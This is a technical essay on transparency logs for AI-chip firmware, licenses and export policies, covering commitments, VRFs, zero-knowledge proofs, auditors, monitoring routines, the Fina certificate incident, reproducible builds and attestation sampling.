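A deliberately slow hash function, like those used to protect passwords, would only slow down guessing. At a tenth of a second per guess, an attacker could still try a million consecutive serial numbers in 28 hours on one processor.

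### Commitments

A commitment mixes the value with a long random number before hashing it. To seal a limit on how many chips can work together, the vendor computes:

```
r          = 32 random bytes
value      = "at most 1,024 chips"
commitment = HASH(r || value)
```

An attacker who suspects the limit is 1,024 can't confirm it without also guessing `r`, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The vendor can later open the commitment by revealing `r` and the value, and anyone can recompute the hash. The vendor can't claim the limit was 4,096, because it can't find another `r` that gives the same hash. It needs a new `r` each time, since two entries with the same value and the same `r` would have identical hashes.

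The chip also needs the opening. Without it, the vendor could log a commitment to one policy and send the chip another. The vendor could encrypt the opening so that only the chip can read it, but then the owner would be running hardware under a policy they can't see.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) used this kind of commitment, built from SHA-256, in a public ledger for secret court orders (*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*). They also considered Pedersen commitments, which hide the value even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, a useful property for a log that nobody can erase. But a quantum computer would let whoever made a Pedersen commitment open it to a different value, so a vendor planning for the 2030s would do better with the SHA-256 version.

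A commitment is hard to search for. If the vendor commits to serial number 731,204 in January and again in February, the two commitments look unrelated, and the chip's owner can't find either without the vendor's help. The vendor could also make a second commitment to the same chip without anyone noticing the duplicate.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) gives each input exactly one output, like a hash, but only the holder of a secret key can compute it. The holder can also produce a proof that the output is correct, which others check with the matching public key. Valsorda uses a VRF in his keyserver to hide users' email addresses. Each 96-byte log entry contains a 64-byte VRF output and a 32-byte hash of the user's encryption key.

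For our vendor, a leaf in the monthly tree of licenses could have the same length:

```
label = VRF(secret key, "chip 731204, March 2027")
terms = HASH(r || allowance)
leaf  = label || terms
```

The owner asks the vendor for the chip's label and its proof, then looks for the label among the month's leaves. If the label appears twice, somebody has licensed the chip twice. The vendor can't hide a second license under an invented label, because that label's proof would fail when checked against the public key. A million leaves a month take up 96 MB, so a large customer could easily download them all.

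The input includes the month so that each chip's pseudonym changes monthly. If the pseudonym were permanent, outsiders could see that one unnamed chip had received twelve licenses and then none. They could also see a gap in licenses when a customer stopped 10,000 chips for repairs.

On Valsorda's keyserver, attackers can still guess email addresses and check them with the server one at a time, and he relies on rate limits to slow them down. A chip vendor can be stricter and require each chip to sign the request for its own label, using the key it already holds for signing attestations.

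Apple, WhatsApp and Signal run key transparency systems, which let people check the encryption keys that a messaging service gives out for its users. These systems commonly use a verifiable random function (VRF) to choose each user's place in a tree, so that a proof about one user doesn't reveal the names of others. Valsorda says they are considerably more complex than his design but offer better privacy and scalability in some settings.

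Anyone who stole the VRF's secret key could test every serial number offline, including those in old entries. The vendor can limit the damage by using a new key each year and destroying the old one once the period for checking has passed. That would not protect against a future quantum computer, which could work out the old secret key from the public key for the type of VRF that Valsorda uses.

Owners can use their labels to check their own chips, but no honest owner would look up a smuggled chip. Its license would be in the tree under a label that a monitor could not interpret.

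### Opening entries after a fixed period

Some details only need to stay confidential for a limited time. Suppose firmware version 14 fixes a serious flaw, and the vendor doesn't want to explain the flaw until most customers have installed the fix. It could log a commitment to a full description of the flaw and a date, 60 days later, for publishing that description. If the description never appeared, or didn't match the commitment, anyone checking the log could tell.

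The visible date is important because institutions forget to lift secrecy. Frankle and colleagues cite Stephen Smith, a US magistrate judge who found that courts often lose track of orders they have sealed, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. In their design, each judge posts a commitment to the order and the date the seal ends. After that date, anyone can ask for the document, though the judge can still refuse.

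If the vendor loses `r` or decides not to reveal it, the committed entry stays sealed. The vendor could split `r` among five trustees so that any three could reconstruct it and any two would learn nothing. The trustees could then open the entry on time without the vendor. Three of them could also open it early, so they should not all work for the same company or government.

Delayed opening works better for thresholds and flaws than for customer lists, which may still be sensitive after ten years. But it protects flaws less than it seems to, because an attacker who has versions 13 and 14 can compare them and may find the flaw within days, regardless of what the log contains.

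### Auditors with access to the secrets

An auditor could make checks that the public can't. Each month our vendor would give the auditor all million licenses, with their random numbers and VRF proofs. The auditor would recompute the leaves and the root, then compare that root with the one in the public log. If the vendor had licensed 10,000 smuggled chips and left them off the auditor's list, the roots would not match. After checking the root, the auditor would compare the serial numbers with export and theft records.

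US law already gives some people this kind of access. The confidentiality rule in the U.S. Code doesn't authorise withholding information from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. A committee with the right jurisdiction can obtain license records at the request of its chairman or ranking minority member, so the majority party can't block the request alone. It can publish confidential information only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Other federal agencies can get access case by case.

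These auditors might well catch a thief or a corrupt official. They would do much less to reassure a foreign customer, because they all belong to the government the customer is worried about. The law makes no similar provision for an auditor from Brazil or India, though the Secretary of Commerce might allow one in the national interest. If the vendor issues the licenses itself, it can agree on auditors with its customers.

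Auditors should publish a signed result every month, even if they report only that the root matched and that every license had a supporting record. If a secret order stopped an auditor from reporting a problem, people could at least see that the result was missing.

### Proving that a sealed policy obeys public rules

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. The vendor could publish a rule that every limit on networked chips must be between 512 and 4,096, then log a commitment to each limit with a proof that the hidden number is in that range.

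Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* had earlier proposed such proofs for a US court that approves national-security surveillance in secret. Frankle and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary surveillance orders. In it, a judge posts a commitment to each order. When a law enforcement agency requests data from a technology company, it posts a commitment to the request, with a proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The prototype could prove three kinds of statement, each with a plausible use in a chip log.

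| What the proof shows | Possible use for chips | Size of the key for checking proofs | Time to check one |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The signer can open the commitment | The vendor knows what it sealed | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments contain the same value | The vendor's policy is the one that the regulator approved | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment contains the same value as one of 1,000 others | A shipment of chips has an export license, without revealing which | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

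Every proof was 287 bytes long. Creating one took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes on a computer with 16 processor cores, and needed a file of up to several hundred megabytes. Proofs for four policies a year would take almost no computing time. But using the largest type of proof for a month's million licenses, at two minutes each, would keep that computer busy for almost four years. If the vendor instead made one proof for each of 2,000 customers, the computer would need less than three days, and a monitor could check all the proofs in about 11 minutes.

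The prototype proved only that values matched, not that a request was lawful in any wider sense. Frankle and colleagues did not implement comparisons such as "less than", though they said their software could support them in principle. Proving compliance with a rule that a sealed policy must cover at least 50,000 chips would be more demanding, because the proof might have to process a list of a million serial numbers.

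Many rules don't need a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip reads the opened policy before applying it and the logged firmware can reject any limit outside the public range. These proofs are more useful for facts that the chip can't check, such as whether a regulator approved the same text or whether other chips received the same rule.

The proofs also depend on a one-time set-up that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several respected institutions carry out the set-up together, which is safe if at least one destroys its share. Rival governments could each take part, so that each would only have to trust itself. STARKs, a newer type of proof, don't need a secret set-up and should also resist quantum computers, but they are much larger, often tens of kilobytes or more.

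In the court system, an agency and a company could collude and log nothing, which Frankle and colleagues concede their cryptography can't detect. Chips that reject unlogged policies remove that option.

Secure multiparty computation lets a group calculate a total without revealing their individual numbers. In a simulation with random data, the central part of the computation took less than 20 seconds to add up figures from 1,000 judges. Competing chip companies could use the same method to publish the number of licensed chips in a country without revealing their own sales.

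### Why Certificate Transparency never hid names

Website certificates raised a similar problem. A certificate for `payroll.example.com` reveals to anyone who reads the log that the company has a server with that name. Drafts of a new version of the Certificate Transparency standard let a certificate authority hide the private part, so the log would show only `?.example.com`. Symantec, then a large certificate authority, offered its customers shortened names and ran a separate log for them. Chrome did not accept redacted entries as evidence of logging. The standards group moved the idea into a separate draft, which expired.

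Redaction removed the information that monitors needed most. The owner of `example.com` could see that somebody had issued a certificate under the domain, but not whether it was for the payroll server or for a login page an attacker had set up. Researchers searching the logs for wrongly issued certificates would have lost the names they were looking for. Both would have had to ask the certificate authority, the party they were trying to check, which name an entry covered.

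Companies that want to keep server names private can buy a wildcard certificate for `*.example.com`, which covers every name at that level of the domain. The closest equivalent for chips is a single policy that applies to a large, published class of chips. Anyone can see what the policy does, but not which chips a customer owns.

### What counts and timing give away

Even if the vendor seals every field, outsiders can still see the number, timing and size of the entries. If the monthly batch grew from 1,000,000 licenses in March to 1,012,000 in April, investors would learn about 12,000 additional chips before the company reported its sales. If a sealed policy appeared the night after a newspaper story about smuggling, outsiders could easily guess what it was for.

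Frankle and colleagues also worried that, in an area with little crime, news that a particular judge had approved surveillance might warn the people under investigation. They suggest that judges post through a higher court, or use a group signature, which shows that somebody in the group signed but not who. They also warn against publishing statistics too often, because readers could match small changes with particular cases. Since their proofs reveal the length of the hidden text, they recommend padding every text to the same length.

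Our vendor could reduce these leaks in several ways:

- **Fixed schedule.** It logs one sealed policy every Monday, and if nothing has changed, the entry contains a commitment to the words "no change". The average wait for a new rule is then three and a half days.
- **Fixed size.** It fills the license tree to the same number of leaves each month with dummy entries that look like real ones.
- **Random order.** It shuffles the leaves, because a customer with 10,000 neighbouring places in the tree could be easy to recognise.

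Emergency policies still stand out. The vendor could log false emergencies as cover, but monitors would soon learn to ignore the real ones.

Padding also weakens the earlier protection against an insider who adds licenses to a batch. If the vendor filled all 1,048,576 places in the tree, 48,576 would be dummies each month, nearly five times as many as the insider needs for 10,000 smuggled chips. Only somebody who could open every leaf would notice that some of the supposed dummies were real licenses. Rounding the total up to the next 10,000 would leave fewer than 10,000 dummies, but it would reveal more about sales.

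### What each hidden field costs

The table assumes that chips reject unlogged objects and that the log shows everyone the same history.

| Hidden field | Covert update that could go unnoticed | Who would miss it | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number in a license | An extra license for a smuggled chip | The public and other chip owners | An auditor who can open the leaves, or the vendor if a thief signed it |
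| Allowance in a license | Ten times the normal allowance for one customer | Everyone except the recipient | An auditor |
| Chips that a policy covers | A special rule for one customer | Other customers, and the target too if only its chips can read the policy | An auditor, or the target if it gets the opening |
| Threshold in a policy | A location limit so loose that smuggled chips pass | The public | An auditor, or an owner who experiments |
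| Number of licenses | Real licenses among the dummies | The public | An auditor who opens every leaf |
| Signer | A policy signed with one regulator's stolen key | The public, and perhaps that regulator | Someone able to trace the group signature |
| Firmware file, with its hash public | A backdoor that every chip receives | Anyone without a readable copy | Inspectors who have the file |
| Firmware product or version | A second build for a few chips | Everyone outside the vendor | An auditor with the missing fields |

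The vendor should never hide a firmware entry's product or version. Competitors learn almost nothing from either, and a monitor needs both to recognise a second build for the same chips. Hiding the signer is nearly as harmful, because the rightful owner of a stolen key might then overlook a false entry signed with it.

### Full publication, sealed licenses or sealed policies

**Full publication** puts every license and policy in the log in readable form. Monitors get the most information this way and don't have to rely on an auditor who might be corrupt or under orders. It works best where the owners have already agreed to declare their chips, for example under a treaty that limits how many each state can run. A commercial vendor's customers would probably object, and a US agency that signed the licenses might not have the legal power to publish them.

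**Sealed licenses under public rules** hide only the details of individual licenses and leave firmware entries and policies readable. The public can see what a standard license allows and how many licenses each batch contains, to the nearest 10,000. Owners use VRF labels to find their own licenses, and auditors open the rest. This suits a company like our vendor, which has a million chips and many competing customers. The main weakness is that an insider could license smuggled chips as part of the normal batch, which only the auditors could detect.

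**Fully sealed policies** also hide the rules. They are easiest to justify for a short time, when publishing a rule would help people evade it. For example, if investigators discover how smugglers are fooling the location check, the vendor could send all chips a sealed policy that detects the trick, and unseal it 60 days later. If policies stayed sealed permanently, owners would be running chips under rules they couldn't read, with only the vendor's auditors to vouch for them, and a state that bought chips from a rival would be unwise to accept that.

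Our vendor should choose sealed licenses under public rules, and allow a sealed policy only as an exception. The public firmware can limit these exceptions by rejecting any sealed policy that lasts more than 60 days, lists individual chips or would switch a chip off.

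## Monitoring the log and investigating what it shows

Our vendor's log gains only about 20 entries in an ordinary year, and a program can read them in under a second. Monitoring takes far longer because people have to decide whether each entry belongs there, obtain the file it refers to, find out what the file does and then act on what they learn.

### The daily routine

A monitor for our vendor would go through these steps once a day:

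1. It fetches the latest checkpoint and checks the log's signature and the witnesses' cosignatures. It rejects old cosignatures, since the operator might be serving a stale checkpoint.
2. It verifies that this checkpoint extends the one it saved the day before.
3. It downloads every new entry and recomputes the root hash.
4. It applies the rules that need no judgement. Each signature must be valid, no product and version may have two image hashes, and a month may have only one license batch.
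5. It looks for an announced release that matches each firmware entry.
6. It downloads the image, hashes it and compares the result with the entry.
7. It passes the image to people or programs that inspect it.
8. It publishes a signed result, and raises an alarm if any step failed.

The monitor should also raise an alarm when an expected entry, such as a month's license batch, doesn't appear. Hof and Carle want the same alarm if a software archive unexpectedly stops publishing.

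Developers can easily leave a step out of a monitor. The first monitor Valsorda published for his keyserver did not check how fresh the checkpoint was, and he later fixed this with about 15 lines of code.

Step 5 is only useful if an intruder who can sign firmware can't also publish the announcement. The vendor should therefore publish announcements from a separate system and require a second person's approval. Each announcement should state the version, the image hash and the reason for the release.

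Chips accept logged firmware before any monitor has looked at it, so owners should wait a week before installing a routine release. For an urgent security fix, they might wait a day, or install it immediately and accept the risk.

### What different parties can check

Some claims in a log can be checked by anyone, but others only by one particular party. In Transparency.dev's examples, anyone can confirm that Go's checksum database never lists two hashes for one module version, while only a website's owner can tell whether a certificate for it is genuine.

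| Who | What they can check | What they can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Whether its build and signing records contain each release | Whether an insider falsified those records |
| Chip owner | Whether its update files match the log, whether its licenses are there, and what its chips report | Whether other customers received special licenses |
| Foreign regulator | Which policies apply to chips in its country, and whether witnesses it trusts signed the checkpoint | Whether another government ordered a release |
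| Independent researcher | Duplicate versions, falling minimum versions, and the behaviour of any published image | Whether the vendor meant to release an image |

The vendor is the best judge of whether somebody has stolen its key, but it is poorly placed to judge its own conduct, so it should put as many claims as possible into a form that anyone can check. The terms of sealed license entries are an exception, because only an auditor who can open the entries can judge them.

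A small data centre needn't run its own monitor. Valsorda mentions two services, gopherwatch and Source Spotter, that watch the Go database and can email people about new entries. A similar service could email every owner of product 0007 when a firmware entry for it appears, though an owner who relied on a single service would be trusting it to report every entry.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

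The Fina case shows that a log can work correctly while nobody responds to what it contains. Cloudflare, an internet company, runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. In early September 2025, Zhang told a public mailing list that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 and that three were still valid (*Incident Report*, 2025). Cloudflare had never asked for them. An attacker who held the matching private key and could intercept a user's traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina.

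Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve unauthorized certificates. The incident report that Perincic filed for Fina, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, lists thirteen because it includes one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate for 1.1.1.1 |
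| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the twelfth |
| 1 September, 05:23 | Somebody posts about the certificates on Hacker News, a discussion site |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a private report and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second private report and misjudges that too |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up the report on the public mailing list |
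| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:34 | Fina revokes the last affected certificate |

More than 18 months passed between the first certificate and the first public report, but once the right people at Cloudflare knew about the problem, the response took less than a day.

Fina said its staff had issued the certificates to test its production system and had entered the wrong addresses. It also said the private keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them. The certificates' contents fit this account, since they name sites such as `test1.hr` and a fictional company called TEST D.D. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it had no way to confirm Fina had destroyed the keys, and it could not have seen an interception close to the user. The log proved that Fina had signed the certificates, but not why it had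 signed them or whether anyone had used them.

Cloudflare was unusually well equipped to notice, because it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to certificates they didn't request. But the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review them all by hand, so it had not turned on alerts for all of its own domains.

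Fina, by contrast, missed the certificates because its internal auditors checked a sample of the certificates it issued to customers and mistakenly left test certificates out of the sample. Once the case was public, outsiders searched the logs for Fina's other mistakes and within about a day found certificates for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them. The Croatian supervisor then asked for an outside audit. Fina hired a firm that had never audited it before and received the results in February 2026.

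It was also partly luck that these certificates were logged. Most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 accepts certificates that aren't in any log, so they would still have worked if Fina hadn't logged them.

Our vendor could make all of these mistakes. Its engineers will want to test firmware on real chips, and they should sign test builds with a separate key that chips in the field don't accept. A monitor that checks only firmware entries would miss a rogue debug permission, much as Cloudflare's alerts missed numerical addresses. The vendor also needs a public place for reports, with staff who can recognise a serious one. Two private reports failed to reach the right people at Cloudflare, which learned of the problem from a public one.

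### What a monitor finds in an ordinary release process

Hof and Carle's replay of Debian's updates from April 2015 to June 2017 gives an idea of what routine monitoring finds when there is no known attack. Besides the missing version increases described earlier, they found that at any time several hundred compiled packages had no matching source code in the release. That number rose sharply in March 2017 and fell in May, when Debian apparently fixed an error. One source package was missing from every release because administrators had removed it from the archive that supplied the historical data. No file's hash differed from the one Debian had listed.

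None of this looks like an attack. But an attacker would also want to ship a package without source code, and a reviewer can't tell from the alert alone whether such a package is malicious.

Checking was fast by comparison. The monitor took about 20 seconds to read each release and a little over 80 seconds to confirm that the log contained every file, so it could have reported the missing sources within minutes of the faulty release. Our vendor makes only four releases a year, so much slower checks would be acceptable. It should run the monitor privately for a few releases and fix whatever triggers alerts before inviting public monitoring.

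### Rebuilding firmware from source

A matching hash shows that the monitor has the right file. To check that the file contains only what the source code specifies, somebody has to rebuild it from that code. The firmware log for the USB Armory, a small open-source computer, supports this. According to Transparency.dev, each entry records the exact revision of the source code, the set of build tools and the hash of the result, so anyone can repeat the build and compare hashes.

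For our vendor's version 14, a monitor would do the following:

1. It downloads the source revision named in the log entry.
2. It installs the same compiler and libraries with the same settings.
3. It builds the image and adds any published parts that it can't produce itself, such as the vendor's signature.
4. It hashes the result and compares it with the log entry.

The build has to produce identical bytes every time. Many build tools insert the current time, the name of a folder or a list of files in whatever order the computer read them, and the hash changes if any of these differ between builds. The vendor has to remove such differences before the first logged release, or every honest rebuild will fail to match the logged hash.

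If the rebuilt image differs, the vendor's build system is suspect. If it matches but contains a backdoor, the backdoor is in the source code, and the change records can help identify who added it. Hof and Carle divide the blame in the same way between Debian's archive and its package maintainers. The comparison could miss a malicious compiler, because everyone who used it would get the same malicious image. Reviewers could build the image again with an unrelated compiler, but the bytes would differ, so they would have to compare what the two images do.

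A monitor can check encrypted firmware without decrypting the vendor's file if the source is public and the log contains the hash of the decrypted image. It rebuilds the image from the source and compares the hashes. Secret source code is a bigger problem than encryption. Google's *Binary Transparency* describes tracing a program back to its original source "where available", and the source for AI chip firmware often isn't available.

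Researchers can still learn a lot from compiled firmware alone. Nvidia reports that one of its security teams examined management firmware common in data-centre servers without the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working attacks. That is encouraging, but these were ordinary programming flaws that nobody had tried to hide. If the vendor keeps the source secret and also encrypts the firmware image, outsiders can't check either one.

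### What private review offers instead

A vendor that won't publish its code can show it to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Cloud companies have long hired such reviewers, but each has kept the results to itself. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, set up a shared scheme called S.A.F.E. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Kelly, 2023) says that AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a public report, for its MI300X line of AI chips.

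NCC Group, a security company, is one of the approved reviewers, and three of its staff describe the procedure in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025). The reviewer first works out which attacks matter for the device, using the vendor's internal documents and circuit diagrams. The review then has up to three levels. At the first, the reviewer looks for flaws in a single component, often by reading the source code. At the second, the reviewer looks at how components interact, and at the third, tests resistance to physical attack. In one recent job, NCC Group tried to make a device's main chip skip its firmware checks by disturbing it, and quickly showed that this was plausible.

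The vendor gets a detailed report, fixes what it chooses to and can ask for a retest, while the public gets at most a short version. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) likewise describes a confidential final report and a digitally signed short one.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the short report. The vendor decides whether to publish it, although it can't claim the scheme's endorsement without doing so. The review also has no pass or fail result. The report records that a review took place and which issues remain open. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a newer set of specific requirements that reviewers can test against, so a report can confirm compliance with them.

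The Open Compute Project wants reviewers to look at firmware updates continuously, not just when a device is new. For a later release, the vendor gives the reviewer a list of the changes along with the code. A vendor hiding a change could leave it off the list, or show the reviewer one version of the code and ship another. The reviewer should therefore compare the new code with the previous release independently, build the image from the code it has read and check the image's hash against the log. If the vendor also logs the signed short report with that hash, owners can see which releases nobody has reviewed.

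A foreign buyer still has to trust the reviewer. Two reviewers from rival countries would be more convincing, if the vendor is willing to let both read its code.

### Comparing running chips with the log

So far the monitor has checked what the chips could run. An owner can check what they are running by using attestation and looking up the reported hashes in the log.

Owners may not be able to look up a chip's report directly in the log, because our vendor's log contains a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each complete image, while a chip may report separate hashes for parts of it. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a guide for its network cards, lists 64-byte hashes of firmware settings alongside version numbers. These values can't match the log's hash, even on a card that hasn't been tampered with. The vendor therefore has to publish how to calculate the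 expected report from an image, and a monitor that has the image should repeat the calculation before owners rely on the published values.

Malicious firmware usually can't lie about itself if the chip's permanent boot code hashes it before it starts, stores the hash where later code can't change it and keeps the signing key out of reach. It can produce a false or misleading report in four situations:

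- It has replaced the code that does the measuring, or exploits a flaw in it.
- It entered through a flaw after start-up. The report then correctly describes the firmware that the chip loaded, but the chip is running something else as well.
- Its author has the chip's signing key, as the researchers behind TEE.fail obtained for some server processors.
- It runs on a component that the report doesn't cover.

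An owner who suspects any of these has to read the chip's storage from outside, which is slow and may require taking a server out of use. In the second situation, even that may not reveal the malicious code, because it may exist only in working memory.

If checks are expensive, owners will want to test only a sample. Suppose somebody has altered 1,000 of the vendor's 1,000,000 chips and inspectors choose 3,000 at random. Each altered chip has a 99.7% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is:

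```
(1 − 3,000 / 1,000,000)^1,000  =  0.997^1,000  ≈  5%
```

The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only ten chips were altered, the same sample would give them a 3% chance.

| Altered chips | Chance that 3,000 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 78% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
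| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |

If all 3,000 sampled chips pass, inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1,000 chips in the fleet are altered, but they can't rule out a smaller number. Sampling the whole fleet is therefore a reasonable way to look for mass smuggling of unlicensed chips, but it is poorly suited to finding an attack on one laboratory.

The laboratory can do much better by sampling its own chips. If the 500 altered chips are all in one data centre with 10,000 chips, one in twenty there is altered, and about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding one. Remote attestation also makes sampling less necessary, because a single computer checking one report a second could check all million chips in 12 days.

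These figures apply only if inspectors choose the chips, the list of chips is complete and the operator gets no warning. An operator who knew which chips would be checked could reinstall the logged firmware on them beforehand. The check must also recognise every altered chip in the sample, so the figures don't apply to firmware that can falsify its report.

### When something doesn't match

A monitor will sooner or later meet one of four problems.

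| Finding | What it proves | Likely innocent causes | Evidence to keep | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained entry | Somebody used the signing key on this object | Test build, emergency fix, late announcement | The entry, its proof, the cosigned checkpoint and the vendor's announcements that day | Vendor can revoke the key or replace the release; owners can refuse to install it |
| Missing image | The archive didn't supply the file when asked | Disk failure, outage, legal removal | Dated requests and replies, and any copy from a customer | Vendor or outside archive can produce the file; owners can wait |
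| Two conflicting checkpoints | The log's key signed two incompatible histories | Restored backup, two copies of the log software running at once | Both checkpoints with all signatures, the proof bundles and the entries | Witnesses can stop signing; vendor and owners can move to another log |
| Chip running unlogged code | The chip's report doesn't match any logged release | Engineering sample, unusual settings, wrong reference values | The signed report, the random number the owner sent, the chip's certificates and a copy of its storage | Owner can isolate the chip; regulator can withhold its next license |

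Investigators should save the evidence before they contact anyone, because web pages and downloads may disappear even though the log entries will remain. A restart can erase malicious code from a chip's working memory, so the owner of a suspicious chip should disconnect it from the network and leave it switched on until a specialist has examined it.

Two checkpoints with the same size but different roots clearly contradict each other. If the sizes differ and the operator doesn't provide a consistency proof, the cause could just be an outage. A monitor that holds all the entries for the larger checkpoint can check by computing the root at the smaller size. If the two roots for that size differ, the monitor should publish both checkpoints immediately, because anyone can verify the contradiction without trusting whoever found it. The signatures don't show whether the operator or someone who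 stole the log's key signed the checkpoints.

A monitor that finds an unexplained entry should first ask the vendor about it and set a short deadline. A day should be enough for a vendor with four releases a year to search its records. If the vendor says the entry was a test build, it should publish the image and the build record, because a vendor under a secret order might say the same thing. If the vendor doesn't answer in time, the monitor should publish the entry and the unanswered question.

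Finding bad firmware in the log doesn't remove it from chips. In the Fina case, Cloudflare could only ask others for help. Microsoft could act because it controls which certificates Windows trusts, and it started blocking the certificates in question about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it. A chip vendor can issue a release that raises the minimum permitted version, but a thief who still has the signing key could keep signing newer versions until the vendor revokes the key. Owners can react sooner by having their update tools block the bad image's hash.

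The chip will keep accepting the bad release because the inclusion proof remains valid. Google acknowledges this limit in its firmware demonstration and outlines an extension in which reviewers attach notes to a logged image and devices check those notes before relying on the image. A chip vendor that adopted this would have to decide whose notes count. If any reviewer could block a release, an attacker could pose as a reviewer and block a security fix.

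### Who would pay for it

Reading the log costs almost nothing. Skilled inspection costs more, but still little compared with the chips. If two specialists, at $10,000 a week each, spent two weeks on each of four releases a year, the bill would be $160,000 a year, or 16 cents per chip for a million chips. Three separate teams would cost 48 cents per chip. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the difficulty is finding someone who will pay for the inspections without controlling the result.

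The vendor has a good reason to pay for monitoring that would reveal a stolen key, but much less reason to pay for a search for its own misconduct. Hof and Carle faced the same difficulty with Debian. They expected organizations to donate monitors, as they already donate download servers, but new users would need a list of trustworthy ones. Debian could be sure the monitors were reliable only if it ran them itself, even though they are supposed to hold Debian to account.

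Donations and sponsors support some of this work. Volunteers and companies run public witnesses for free, and several technology companies fund Valsorda's organization, Geomys, to maintain open-source software. Cloudflare used crt.sh, a free search tool that another company, Sectigo, maintains, to investigate the Fina certificates. But reading a large firmware image every three months takes far more skill than running a witness, and volunteers may lose interest after two years without an incident.

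Large customers are the most promising source of funding for monitors. They bear the damage from a targeted update, and several of them already pay for private firmware reviews. They could put a fixed sum per chip into a common fund and choose the monitors together. The vendor could also contribute, under a contract that doesn't let it cancel over a finding it dislikes. Governments that buy foreign chips should pay for at least one monitor of their own, since monitors chosen by the vendor's biggest customers might not look hard for signs of an order from those customers' government.

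Whoever pays the monitors should occasionally test whether they are checking the log. The vendor could write a short note, such as "this is a drill", log its hash as though it were a new firmware release, and see which monitors ask about it. No chip could run the note as firmware, and the vendor could later prove that the entry was harmless by publishing the text. A monitor that hadn't asked about the entry within a few days would have to explain why before it was paid again.
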